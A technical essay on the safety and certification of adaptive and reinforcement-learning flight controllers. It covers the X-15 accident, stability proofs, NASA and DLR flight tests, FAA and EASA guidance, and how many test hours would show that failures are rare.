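The electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gains down. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the average gain as a measure of whether the aircraft needed its reaction control rockets. It switched them on when the gain rose to the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%. Thompson and Welsh report that the noise therefore kept the rockets off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and that no light or instrument showed the pilot they were off.

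NASA's engineers had already seen a version of this problem in the simulator, where a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to disconnect the rockets. They added a filter against large, slow stick movements and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips in gain, but neither change was enough to handle minutes of electrical noise.

When Adams took over with the manual controller, he apparently misread his display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. By the time the aircraft had descended to 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, and it entered a spin. The rapid rotation and large stick commands hid the oscillation that would normally have reduced the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum.

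The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. As the air became denser, the controller needed a much lower gain in pitch, but the gain stayed high and the loop became unstable. The horizontal stabilizers swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Because these surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet.

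### How far the adaptive system was to blame

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations induced by the MH-96 produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the start of the accident to the experiment in the wing-tip pod. Management had not required environmental testing of the experiment because nobody considered it critical to the flight. Thompson and Welsh note that the flight control system was supposedly isolated from such disturbances. IEC 61508 requires evidence of this kind of independence.

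Ground controllers also missed several warnings. Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, and 15 seconds later a ground controller told him he was looking "real good". Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear sign of malfunction. They also think Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillations. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) adds instrumentation failures and oversights in the design of the pilot's interface.

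Thompson and Welsh write that the loss "cannot be attributed solely to the adaptive concept", since faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this particular problem. But they do not absolve the adaptive feature, because in theory it could cope with such practical limitations. They write that the system worked as designed, but its design did not account for this combination of conditions.

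That division seems fair. The MH-96 did not cause the arcing or the pilot's misreading, but because of its gain rule, the electrical noise led to the loss of the rockets, and the aircraft later broke up after it had recovered from a spin. A fixed gain could not have risen to its maximum during the spin.

### What a stability proof provides

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky point out in their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. Later adaptive controllers often have one, based on a Lyapunov function.

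Let x be an unwanted rate of rotation that the controller should bring to zero. Suppose the aircraft obeys

dx/dt = ax + u

where u is the control action and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the rotation speeds up when the controller does nothing. The controller applies u = −kx and adjusts its gain k by the rule

dk/dt = γx²

where the positive constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. A gain of k* = a + 1 would make the rotation die away steadily. The designer does not know k*, but can still use it in the proof. Define

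V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V is zero when the rotation has stopped and the gain equals k*, and positive otherwise. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x(ax − kx) + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x²

The terms with k cancel, so V cannot grow, whatever the current gain is. Both x and k therefore stay within bounds set by the starting value of V, and x tends to zero. But there is no general recipe for finding a suitable V, and Vernade and colleagues describe finding one as hard work that takes skill and experience.

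### The conditions behind the proof

The proof holds only if the designer knows that u acts directly on x and in which direction. If damage reversed the effect of the control surface, a rising gain would make the rotation worse.

Disturbances also have to be limited, and the rule needs protection against them. Adding a steady gust d to the equation gives dV/dt = −x² + xd, which is positive whenever x lies between zero and d. The gust keeps x away from zero, so k keeps rising as long as the gust lasts. Designers often prevent this by adding a term that reduces the gains when they exceed a set size.

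The third condition, that the actuators stay within their limits, matters most for the X-15. Suppose a = 1 and the actuator can deliver at most 10 units in either direction. At x = 12, the best it can achieve is dx/dt = 12 − 10 = 2, so the rotation speeds up however high the gain is. The terms with k no longer cancel, because that required the aircraft to receive the full action −kx. The rule still raises k at a rate of 144γ, although a higher gain can't produce more force. If the rotation later slows for another reason, the controller is left with a gain that may be far too high for a real actuator with delays. The MH-96 used a different rule, but it came out of the spin in a similar condition.

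Even when all these conditions hold, the proof does not show that k reaches k*, because the gain stops changing once x is zero. To learn the correct values of several gains, a controller needs inputs varied enough to distinguish their effects, and a long, quiet flight does not provide them. Good performance in calm conditions is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller has learned how the aircraft behaves.

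### A later design in a simulation of the accident

Dydek and colleagues simulated an X-15 that could move and rotate in all directions, using aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and theory. They reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions and used a conventional controller in place of the pilot. To represent the electrical disturbance, they reduced the effectiveness of the right-hand pitch and roll surface by 80%, 80 seconds into the run.

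The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain also began to oscillate. But unlike in 1967, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a new design that added adaptive corrections to a conventional controller. The conventional controller used gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight, and the adaptive part had a limit on the size of its parameters. Because the designers knew how far each surface could move, the controller could calculate how much of the tracking error came from saturation and adapt only to the rest. With the same loss of effectiveness, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as without the failure, although its surfaces spent long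 periods at or near their limits. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) returns to the accident with a Lyapunov-based design that also combines scheduled gains with an allowance for saturation.

The 2008 paper's simulation does not support its conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. The simulated failure was a permanently weakened control surface, whereas on the real flight noise lowered the gains and disabled the reaction controls. The simulated aircraft had no reaction controls. The new controller also allowed for limits on how far a surface can move, but the stabilizers in 1967 had reached the limit on how fast they could move. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) later dealt with both limits in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*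 by adding a filter to the control path and modifying the adaptation rule.

The 2008 paper relies for its stability proof on *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky. That proof guarantees bounded behaviour if the commands vary slowly enough, but a pilot fighting a spin may not be able to keep them that slow. An adaptation rule also cannot provide more force than the actuators can produce. In the small example, an aircraft rotating at more than 10 units cannot recover, so a guarantee has to state the starting conditions for which it holds. Barrier functions, which many safety filters use, describe the region of such conditions explicitly.

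### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006 NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15. The controller used a model of the aircraft to work out which control surface movements would produce the desired response. Damage makes such a model wrong, and the networks used the resulting errors to adjust the controller's gains without first identifying what had failed.

NASA restricted the experiment rather than relying on the network to work correctly. A NASA fact sheet describes tests on a ground bench, followed by flights in a limited range of conditions. Software simulated the failures, and the engineers chose ones that the structure and the pilot could safely handle. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* describes a conventional mode for the aircraft's primary flight control software and an enhanced mode for the research software.

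*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) describes a simulated failure in which a stabilator, a movable tail surface, froze in place. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth) describes a simulated loss of stability in pitch. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) reports that the network showed potential when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. The network was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and amplify its movements.

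These oscillations show another limit of stability proofs. A proof usually treats the command as an external signal, but a pilot reacts to what the aircraft does and adapts at the same time as the controller. Factory operators could likewise change how they work in response to a learning machine.

### What applies to reinforcement learning

The MH-96 and the F-15 network adjusted themselves to follow a desired response. Neither tried random actions to find a higher long-term reward, so these cases provide no evidence about the risks of exploration.

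Misleading signals are also a problem for reinforcement learners, which adjust their policies according to rewards and estimated values that a faulty sensor can corrupt. Saturation can cause errors too. If the policy commands 20 units of braking and the brakes deliver 10, the critic may attribute the result to 20 units. Recording the delivered action helps if the machine can measure it. Errors may also last longer than in the MH-96, whose gains could recover once the noise stopped, because a network that has learned from bad data may keep the effects in its parameters.

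The proofs carry over only in special cases. Vernade and colleagues give one where the system is linear, its equations are known and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the action. The lowest achievable total of future costs, J, is then also a Lyapunov function. Under the best policy, without disturbances, each step reduces J by exactly the cost of that step:

J(next state) − J(current state) = −cost of the step ≤ 0

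A reinforcement learner that knew J exactly would have a stability proof as well as a good policy. But its critic only estimates J, and when the critic is a large neural network, usually no one can show that the estimate decreases from every state.

### Certification gaps since 2008

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, found that gain scheduling was already in use, but that no controller with a learning algorithm had reached commercial service. Jacklin, who worked at NASA, put this down to the certification process. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, who tested an online learner on a Cessna Citation, still list these gaps for adaptive control:

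- undefined specifications
- difficulties in proving stability
- too few realistic simulations that include nonlinear effects
- a lack of effective monitoring tools
- no certification plan that covers robustness and sensitivity to the control architecture
- unpredictable results from intelligent and reasoning algorithms

The gap in stability proofs has narrowed most, at least for controllers with a known structure. Gaudio and colleagues cover actuator limits that earlier proofs left out. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that L1 adaptive control, another family of designs, closes some of the certification gaps. NASA's analysis of an adaptive addition to a conventional controller for the Space Launch System rocket included a Lyapunov analysis, stability calculations with the adaptive gain held at different fixed values, and simulations with wider variations than usual. The fixed-gain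 calculations are practical only because there are few values to try.

Better simulation has helped where engineers already have good flight data, but it can't cover a failure that nobody thought to include. Wide gaps remain in specification and certification planning. Rockwell Collins and SIFT explain that civil aviation certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. A controller meant to handle unforeseen damage does not fit that assumption. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a study of what its software standards would require of adaptive systems, but according to Konatala and colleagues, it had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace by 2024. They add that guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, covered machine learning that assists people or works with them,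 but excluded more autonomous systems such as their own controller.

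## Flight tests of an online-learning controller on a Cessna Citation

Konatala and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology, flew their online-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II in November 2022, August 2023 and December 2023. The Citation is a small jet certified under CS-25, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes, and the team describes the tests as a world first for that category. The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training, so it relied only on measurements taken in flight.

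The controller only had to make the aircraft's pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls) or roll rate follow a command. It did not control the pitch or roll angle, so the aircraft could end a manoeuvre slightly off level. The team's larger aim is a controller that can recover an aircraft after an unforeseen failure, when a model of the intact aircraft no longer describes it accurately.

### From a measurement to a movement of the elevator

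The algorithm is called incremental approximate dynamic programming. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) give its equations in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25*. The equations amount to four steps.

First, the controller identifies a simple model of the aircraft. Over a very short time, even a complicated aircraft responds almost linearly, so

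next change in state ≈ F × last change in state + G × change in control surface

For pitch, the state is the pitch rate and the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The matrix F describes how a change in the state carries over from one moment to the next. G describes how strongly the elevator acts, and in which direction.

The controller estimates F and G by recursive least squares. It predicts the next change, compares the prediction with the sensor readings, and adjusts both matrices to reduce the error. A forgetting factor gives older measurements less weight. The team set it to 0.99593 for pitch, which halves a measurement's weight in about 0.17 seconds at 1,000 updates a second. The model can therefore follow a sudden change in the aircraft, but it has little data to average out noise.

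Second, the controller calculates the cost of the current moment:

cost = Q × (actual rate − commanded rate)² + R × (deflection of the surface)²

With Q = 50 and R = 1, the settings for pitch, accurate tracking matters much more than sparing the elevator.

Third, it estimates the cost-to-go, the discounted sum of this cost and all later ones. The estimate does the same job as the critic in the water-tank example, with costs in place of rewards, but it is a quadratic formula and not a neural network. The formula is XᵀPX, where X lists the state and the commanded rate, and P is a small matrix of learned numbers, the kernel matrix. The controller fits P to a batch of recent data so that the two sides of this equation agree as closely as possible:

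XᵀPX = cost now + γ × (next X)ᵀP(next X)

The team set the discount factor γ to 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts for only about 1% of its full value. Discounting also makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the predicted next state.

Fourth, the controller improves its policy by choosing the increment Δδ that minimises the estimated cost-to-go:

Δδ = −(R + γGᵀPG)⁻¹ (Rδ + γGᵀPX + γGᵀPFΔX)

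Here δ is the last deflection of the surface and ΔX is the last change in X. The flight control computer adds the increment to the measured position of the surface and sends the sum to the actuator. It also adds a small sine wave, because the first step cannot learn from a surface that hardly moves. This sine wave is the controller's form of exploration, and it is much milder than the random exploration that ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns about.

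The controller updates its model and the surface command 1,000 times a second. It updates the kernel matrix, which takes more computation, only 20 times a second. Every step has to finish within a millisecond to stay synchronised with the rest of the system, so the team had to optimise the matrix calculations.

### A learner that engineers can read

With two states and one control surface, F has four entries and G has two, each with a physical meaning. A positive elevator deflection pushes the nose down, so the entry of G that links the elevator to the pitch rate must be negative. Engineers can't check individual weights in a deep network this way.

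In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (2024), the journal version of their account, Konatala, Milz and colleagues say they chose the algorithm partly because they wanted few, interpretable learning parameters, low data requirements and quick convergence on a conventional flight control computer. A neural network could represent a more complicated cost-to-go, but it would need more computation and more data. The simple formulas used instead are good approximations only while the aircraft stays close to the path the controller expects.

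### Learning in phases and learning all the time

The team used two learning schedules, starting with sequential learning because running one part of the algorithm at a time makes faults easier to locate. In the first successful pitch trial, the elevator made a set pattern of movements for 20 seconds without feedback while the controller learned F and G. The controller then held both matrices constant and began following a pitch rate command. Between the 55th and 60th seconds, it fitted P to data collected since the 35th second. It then tracked the command with all its parameters fixed until the 100th second.

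Continuous learning also starts with 20 to 25 seconds without feedback. After that, the model, the cost estimate and the policy keep changing until the trial ends.

Sequential learning produces a frozen controller, but nobody examines it before it takes over. Continuous learning is fully online.

### Fifteen requirements and the checks behind them

Before the flights the team wrote down 15 requirements. They checked eleven.

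| Requirement | Main check |
|---|---|
| Follow pitch and roll rate commands | Simulation and flight |
| Work without prior knowledge of the aircraft | Flight |
| Keep learning stably over longer manoeuvres | Flight |
| Adapt to changes in flaps and landing gear | Flight |
| Behave consistently in similar conditions | Repeated flights |
| Cope with different speeds and altitudes | Simulation |
| Cope with errors in the aircraft model | Worst-case search in simulation |
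| Tolerate changes in the tuning parameters | Simulation |
| Tolerate sensor noise, bias and delay | Comparison of simulations with flight data |
| Make the learning explainable after the flight | Separate tests of each part, analysis of recorded data |
| Allow monitoring during the flight | Live data stream |
| Reject wind and turbulence | None |
| Limit overshoot, rise time and lasting error | None |
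| Tolerate an engine failure | None |
| Give good handling qualities | None |

Several items on this list specify only "acceptable" behaviour, without a number. In 2008, Jacklin listed undefined specifications among the certification gaps, and this list only partly fills that gap.

The team first checked the controller in a detailed simulation of the Citation that earlier researchers had validated against flight data. The simulation modelled the actuators, including effects such as the stretch and friction of the control cables. The team then translated the controller automatically into C code and ran the code in the same simulation to check that the translation had not changed the controller's behaviour.

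Konatala and colleagues simulated the controller at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second, at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Tracking got worse at lower speeds because the controller's state and cost include neither airspeed nor altitude. The team then varied Q with dynamic pressure, a measure of the force of the oncoming air. This made the errors more even but brought back some of the scheduling that adaptive controllers since the X-15 had been meant to replace. The team acknowledges that the controller still cannot handle large changes in operating conditions.

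The worst-case search was the most demanding of the simulated checks. Engineers can calculate stability margins for a fixed linear controller, but the theory for adaptive controllers provides few comparable measures. The team instead used a genetic algorithm, which generates many variants of the aircraft model and repeatedly combines and alters those the controller handles worst. They then retuned Q for the variant with the largest tracking error. The full procedure repeats the search and retuning until no more unsatisfactory cases are found, then simulates randomly chosen variants to produce a statistical estimate.

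The variants in the search differed from the standard model by up to 10% in damping and control surface effectiveness, by 5 to 10% in moments of inertia, and by a few centimetres in the centre of gravity. These ranges are sensible for an intact aircraft whose data are slightly wrong. A jammed or missing surface lies far outside them, so the search gives little evidence about the failures the controller was designed to handle.

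### The missing hardware test

The team's next planned step was a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft in real time. They could not run it because they had no version of the aircraft model that would connect to the computer's real-time software. They went on to ground tests with the actual aircraft, which the conference and journal papers also call hardware-in-the-loop tests.

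Ground tests can confirm that sensors and actuators are connected correctly and that the computer can keep up with the calculations. But moving the elevator of a parked aircraft does not change its pitch rate, so the controller cannot learn how the aircraft responds. The ground tests also checked the signs of the controller's commands, but this check could not catch a wrong sign that the controller learned later, in the air.

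The gap matters most for the requirement on sensor noise, bias and delay. Konatala and colleagues mark it as checked because the two kinds of simulation and the flight data looked similar. In the conference paper, however, they report that sensitivity to these sensor effects was hard to verify in simulation because they lacked accurate sensor models. The real sensors have noticeable delays, including about 100 milliseconds for the angle of attack, which is more than half the time it takes a measurement to lose half its weight.

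### What happened in 36 trials

The team marked seven of the 36 trials as unsuccessful.

| Campaign | Trials | Unsuccessful | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Inverted model parameters in two pitch trials; two roll trials in which the aircraft left level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | A roll trial in which the controller fixed its parameters too early and the aircraft left level flight |
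| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Two roll trials with successive flap changes to 40 degrees and back |

The marks show whether the response matched the design specifications, and they involve some judgement. For example, the first trial is marked successful even though the response oscillated, while a later roll trial with oscillations and a high prediction error is marked unsuccessful.

In the two pitch trials with inverted parameters, the controller had learned the wrong sign for G. A simplified case with one state shows what follows. If the surface starts at neutral and nothing has just changed, the formula for the increment becomes

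Δδ = −γGPx / (R + γG²P)

where x is the rate error. Take γ = 0.4, R = 1 and, for illustration, P = 50 and G = −0.1. If the nose is rising one unit too fast, the increment is about +1.7, which pushes the nose down. With G = +0.1, the increment is −1.7 and the nose rises even faster. The denominator stays the same, so the controller acts with full strength in the wrong direction.

On the Citation, an abnormal elevator command of this kind took the aircraft into what the team calls an off-nominal flight condition. The wrong values also made the kernel matrix lose positive definiteness, the property that guarantees a positive cost for every deviation. The stability proof for adaptive control in the previous section assumed that the designer knows which direction the control acts in. This controller had to learn that direction, and it got it wrong in two of its first four trials.

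Konatala and colleagues found the fault by reading the recorded matrices. They point to noise as the cause, because the model updates so often, and want to investigate the sensor delays and filters. Updating the model less often or penalizing sign reversals might help.

The roll trials failed for a different reason. The Citation slowly rolls away from level flight on its own, and the set pattern of aileron movements pushed it further to one side before the controller had learned enough to correct it. For the August trials, the team chose more symmetrical movements and shortened the learning phases. The aircraft stayed level during the first phase, but the shorter training phase ended before the kernel matrix had settled. The controller froze the matrix at these unfinished values and steered the aircraft away from level flight.

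### Continuous learning did better than freezing in flight

After that failure the team switched to continuous learning, and all eleven remaining trials in August succeeded, whereas five of the ten sequential trials had failed. Konatala and colleagues think continuous learning may have done better because the controller could keep correcting its model. Its estimate of G was still wrong at times, but the controller compensated and kept control.

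This result goes against the assumption that freezing a controller makes it safer. A controller frozen with a wrong value can't correct it. But the frozen policies in these trials were less than two minutes old and untested, so the result may not apply to a policy that engineers freeze on the ground and examine for months. The comparison was also not a controlled experiment, since the continuous trials came later and benefited from better test signals and from what the team had learned.

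The trials were too short to reveal slow deterioration. The trials the papers describe in detail lasted around 80 to 100 seconds, or somewhat longer when the flaps moved, and the team reset all learned parameters after each one. Thirty-six short trials also cannot establish that dangerous failures are rare.

### Flaps as a stand-in for damage

Extending the flaps or landing gear changes how an aircraft responds, so the team used both to test indirectly whether the controller could adapt to failures. In August the pilots set the configuration before engaging the controller. It followed roll commands with the landing gear down, with the flaps at 15 degrees, and with the flaps at 40 degrees, though with slight oscillations in the last case.

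The team also measured how much the learned matrices differed between trials. For each pair of trials, they calculated the Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and summed it over time. The kernel matrix differed most between the normal configuration and flaps at 40 degrees, which suggests that the policy had adapted to the aircraft. An assessor could use this measure to track changes in a controller, but would still need to know how large a difference is safe.

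In December the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. The controller handled a landing gear change in one trial and flaps at 15 degrees in three. The other two trials, in which the flaps moved from 0 to 15 to 40 degrees and back, were unsuccessful.

Konatala and colleagues nevertheless count the adaptation requirement as met, citing a trial in which moving the flaps to 15 degrees and back did not disturb the tracking. The evidence supports this conclusion for moderate changes. The controller failed both times with the largest change the team tried during learning, and damage in an emergency could be more severe and would come without warning.

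### What protected the aircraft and crew

In their journal paper, Konatala and colleagues describe several limits on the trials. The controller handled only one axis at a time, while the surfaces for the other axis stayed in their trimmed positions. A program generated the commands, so no pilot was reacting to the controller. The team agreed on the airspace with the pilots beforehand and set limits on the flight conditions with the technicians. Resetting the parameters after each trial also kept harmful changes from carrying over to the next.

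The conference paper also describes the technical safeguards. The learner's commands went through an experimental fly-by-wire system that was separately certified under CS-25, and the aircraft kept its ordinary cable controls. An engineer could disengage or reset the controller from one laptop, and the team watched its data live on another. The team also introduced the algorithm in stages. On early flights the controller only identified the model, and the team analysed the results on the ground before letting it train a policy and, later, use one.

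A watchdog program compared the model's predictions with the measured motion so that the team could intervene if the model deteriorated. Prediction error is an imperfect warning. One pitch trial in November had decent tracking despite a high prediction error, while the failed August trial had good predictions but an unfinished policy. The team suggests monitoring the kernel matrix and other internal values in the same way.

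Apart from the watchdog, these protections did not depend on the learner or its model, and the crew could always fall back on an intact aircraft with working conventional controls. The team envisions the controller as a "potential lifeline" in emergencies, when the conventional controls may no longer work. The 20 seconds of learning without feedback could also be too long for a damaged aircraft, unless the learner had already been running.

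### What a certification case would have to add

An emergency controller would have to work under the conditions that the four unchecked requirements cover. Turbulence is particularly difficult because a gust can look like an effect of the control surface. According to the team, the controller must be sensitive enough to detect that the aircraft has changed, but not so sensitive that it reacts to turbulence and noise. Assessing handling qualities requires tests with pilots, but the team excluded pilots' interaction with the controller. On NASA's F-15, that kind of interaction produced oscillations. Nobody has yet tested the controller with a failed engine. Nobody has tested it with a stuck control surface on the Citation either, although an earlier simulation of an F-16 included a control surface failure.

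The equations also contain no limits on how far or how fast a control surface can move. Konatala and colleagues say designers could add both limits. The X-15 broke up after its stabilizers reached their maximum speed, so a certification authority would probably require these limits.

The team's claim that sensor problems make the controller fail only if a sensor breaks down completely also needs more support. The team argues that the controller tolerates mismatched or reversed sensor signals because it assumes nothing about the aircraft, but in the November trials, noise alone may have been enough to give the controller a reversed model.

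A promising approach would be to certify the program and limit what it can learn. Only the numbers in F, G and P change in flight, while the code stays the same. The developer could specify a permitted range for each entry, as IEC 61508 expects for software whose behaviour depends on data, and block any controller whose G has the wrong sign. This is feasible for a few matrices with a physical meaning. But each limit relies on prior knowledge of the aircraft, which the controller was meant not to need, and limits that suit an intact aircraft may exclude the values the controller needs after damage.

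### Aviation guidance on learning in operation

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. This is difficult for the Citation's controller, because the policy that flies the aircraft does not exist until the flight. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The agency warns that learning AI may degrade its own performance and weaken its "original safety profile", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

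In a presentation of the roadmap, the FAA (2024) says its principles include working incrementally and using as much existing regulation as possible. But the FAA's machine learning web page, *Technical Discipline*, says traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that continuously improve during their operating life. An applicant can at least start from the existing rules for a frozen controller, but would have to propose a new kind of evidence for an online learner.

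European guidance has moved further towards covering reinforcement learning but is unfinished. The March 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and left reinforcement learning for a later update. Even for supervised learning, the agency would at first accept no machine learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. Controlling the elevator of a passenger aircraft would normally be one of those functions.

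EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. The concept paper is meant to prepare for future rules and does not authorise anything.

Separately from the flight tests, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet issued its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

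Industry standards are meant to supply some of the detailed methods. EASA's 2024 paper refers to one, ARP6983/ED-324, that a joint group of the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was still writing. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, explains that new methods are needed because development is shifting from a basis in requirements to a basis in data, and existing standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for data-based development.

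The Citation's controller does not fit well with EASA's "learning assurance", the planned work of showing that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. For a trained network, much of this work consists of checking whether the training data represent the conditions of use, but the Citation's controller has no training data before take-off. Its developer would have to show that the controller learns correctly from whatever data a flight provides, and that any incorrect learning is detected within seconds.

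In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. On the first question, the Citation team has its flap and landing gear trials, two of which failed at the most extreme setting. It can partly answer the second with its watchdog and readable matrices.

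No adaptive flight control system appears to have received civil approval yet, and research on the same type of aircraft is moving towards controllers that are harder to interpret. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) combines a deep reinforcement learning policy, trained offline, with a layer that adapts it online when the aircraft changes. The controller therefore has a usable policy from the start, but its certification case would have to cover both the deep network and the changes that the online layer makes to its policy.

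## How many test hours a changing controller would need

The 36 Citation trials lasted about 100 seconds each, for a total of about one hour of flight under the learning controller. Showing that dangerous failures are rare takes far more hours, and even a very long test is hard to interpret if the controller keeps learning.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is

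P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

The developer wants to show that λ is below a limit r, and sees no failures in t hours. If λ were r or higher, the chance of such a clean run would be at most e^(−rt). Setting that chance to 5% gives the length of the test:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One controller running nonstop | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
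| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The first two rates are the upper bounds of the SIL 1 and SIL 2 bands, and the third is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

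A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r hours. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% confidence level means a controller with a failure rate above r would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the controller is safe with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an assessor who starts from complete ignorance, t hours without failure give only an even chance of surviving another t hours.

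An hour without failures on the Citation would have ruled out only failure rates above three an hour. The team's longest run of successful trials was eleven, with continuous learning. A controller that failed 24% of its trials would have a 5% chance of such a run, and two of the 15 trials in the next campaign failed. Reaching 300,000 hours would take about 11 million trials of this length. An hour was enough for the team's aim, which was to find out whether the controller could learn in the air at all.

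### What learning does to the calculation

If the failure rate varies, a test without dangerous failures bounds only the average rate over the test. Suppose a controller never fails dangerously for 299,000 hours, then learns something harmful and fails at a rate of one in 1,000 hours for the last 1,000. It still has a 37% chance of completing the test without a dangerous failure, although its final rate is a hundred times the limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that a changing rate requires even more testing, because testers have to examine the system at every age that matters. For a learning controller, this would mean separate tests after a week, a month and a year of learning.

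The developer could instead treat each update as a new controller and restart the count of test hours. If 100 identical controllers receive the same update every day, each version accumulates 2,400 hours. A day without failures then rules out only rates above one failure in 800 hours. If the controllers learn separately, each daily version accumulates just 24 hours, which is enough to rule out only rates above one failure in eight hours.

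Separate learning also undermines the last column of the table. A hundred frozen copies share one design, so 3,000 hours on each provide 300,000 hours of evidence about it. Once the copies have learned separately, each is its own design with only 3,000 hours of evidence, enough at best to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 per hour. Suppose 99 copies never fail and one fails at a rate of three in 10,000 per hour. The fleet average is then three in a million per hour, well within a limit of one in 100,000, but the people near the bad copy face 30 times the limit. The fleet would have a 41% chance of completing its 300,000 hours without a failure that revealed the bad copy.

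The maker can still pool the hours to support a weaker claim, that a randomly chosen copy of the learning program is unlikely to fail after a stated period of learning. The Citation trials fit this pattern because the team reset the parameters each time, although it also changed the learning schedule between trials. But this claim is about the average copy, while a SIL applies to the safety function in a particular machine.

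Even the pooled claim requires failures to be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. Learning controllers could easily produce such correlations. For example, the controllers in a fleet of trucks might all learn the same bad habit during a mild winter.

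### The limits described in 1993

The 1993 papers by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini are about ordinary software that does not learn, so the limits they describe also apply to frozen controllers.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. With 100 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 11,415 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

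Researchers have also checked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from past improvement. In a reliability growth model, testers remove each fault as they find it and project the falling failure rate forward. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolating from a learning controller's rising reward curve is even harder to justify, because the reward does not measure dangerous failures.

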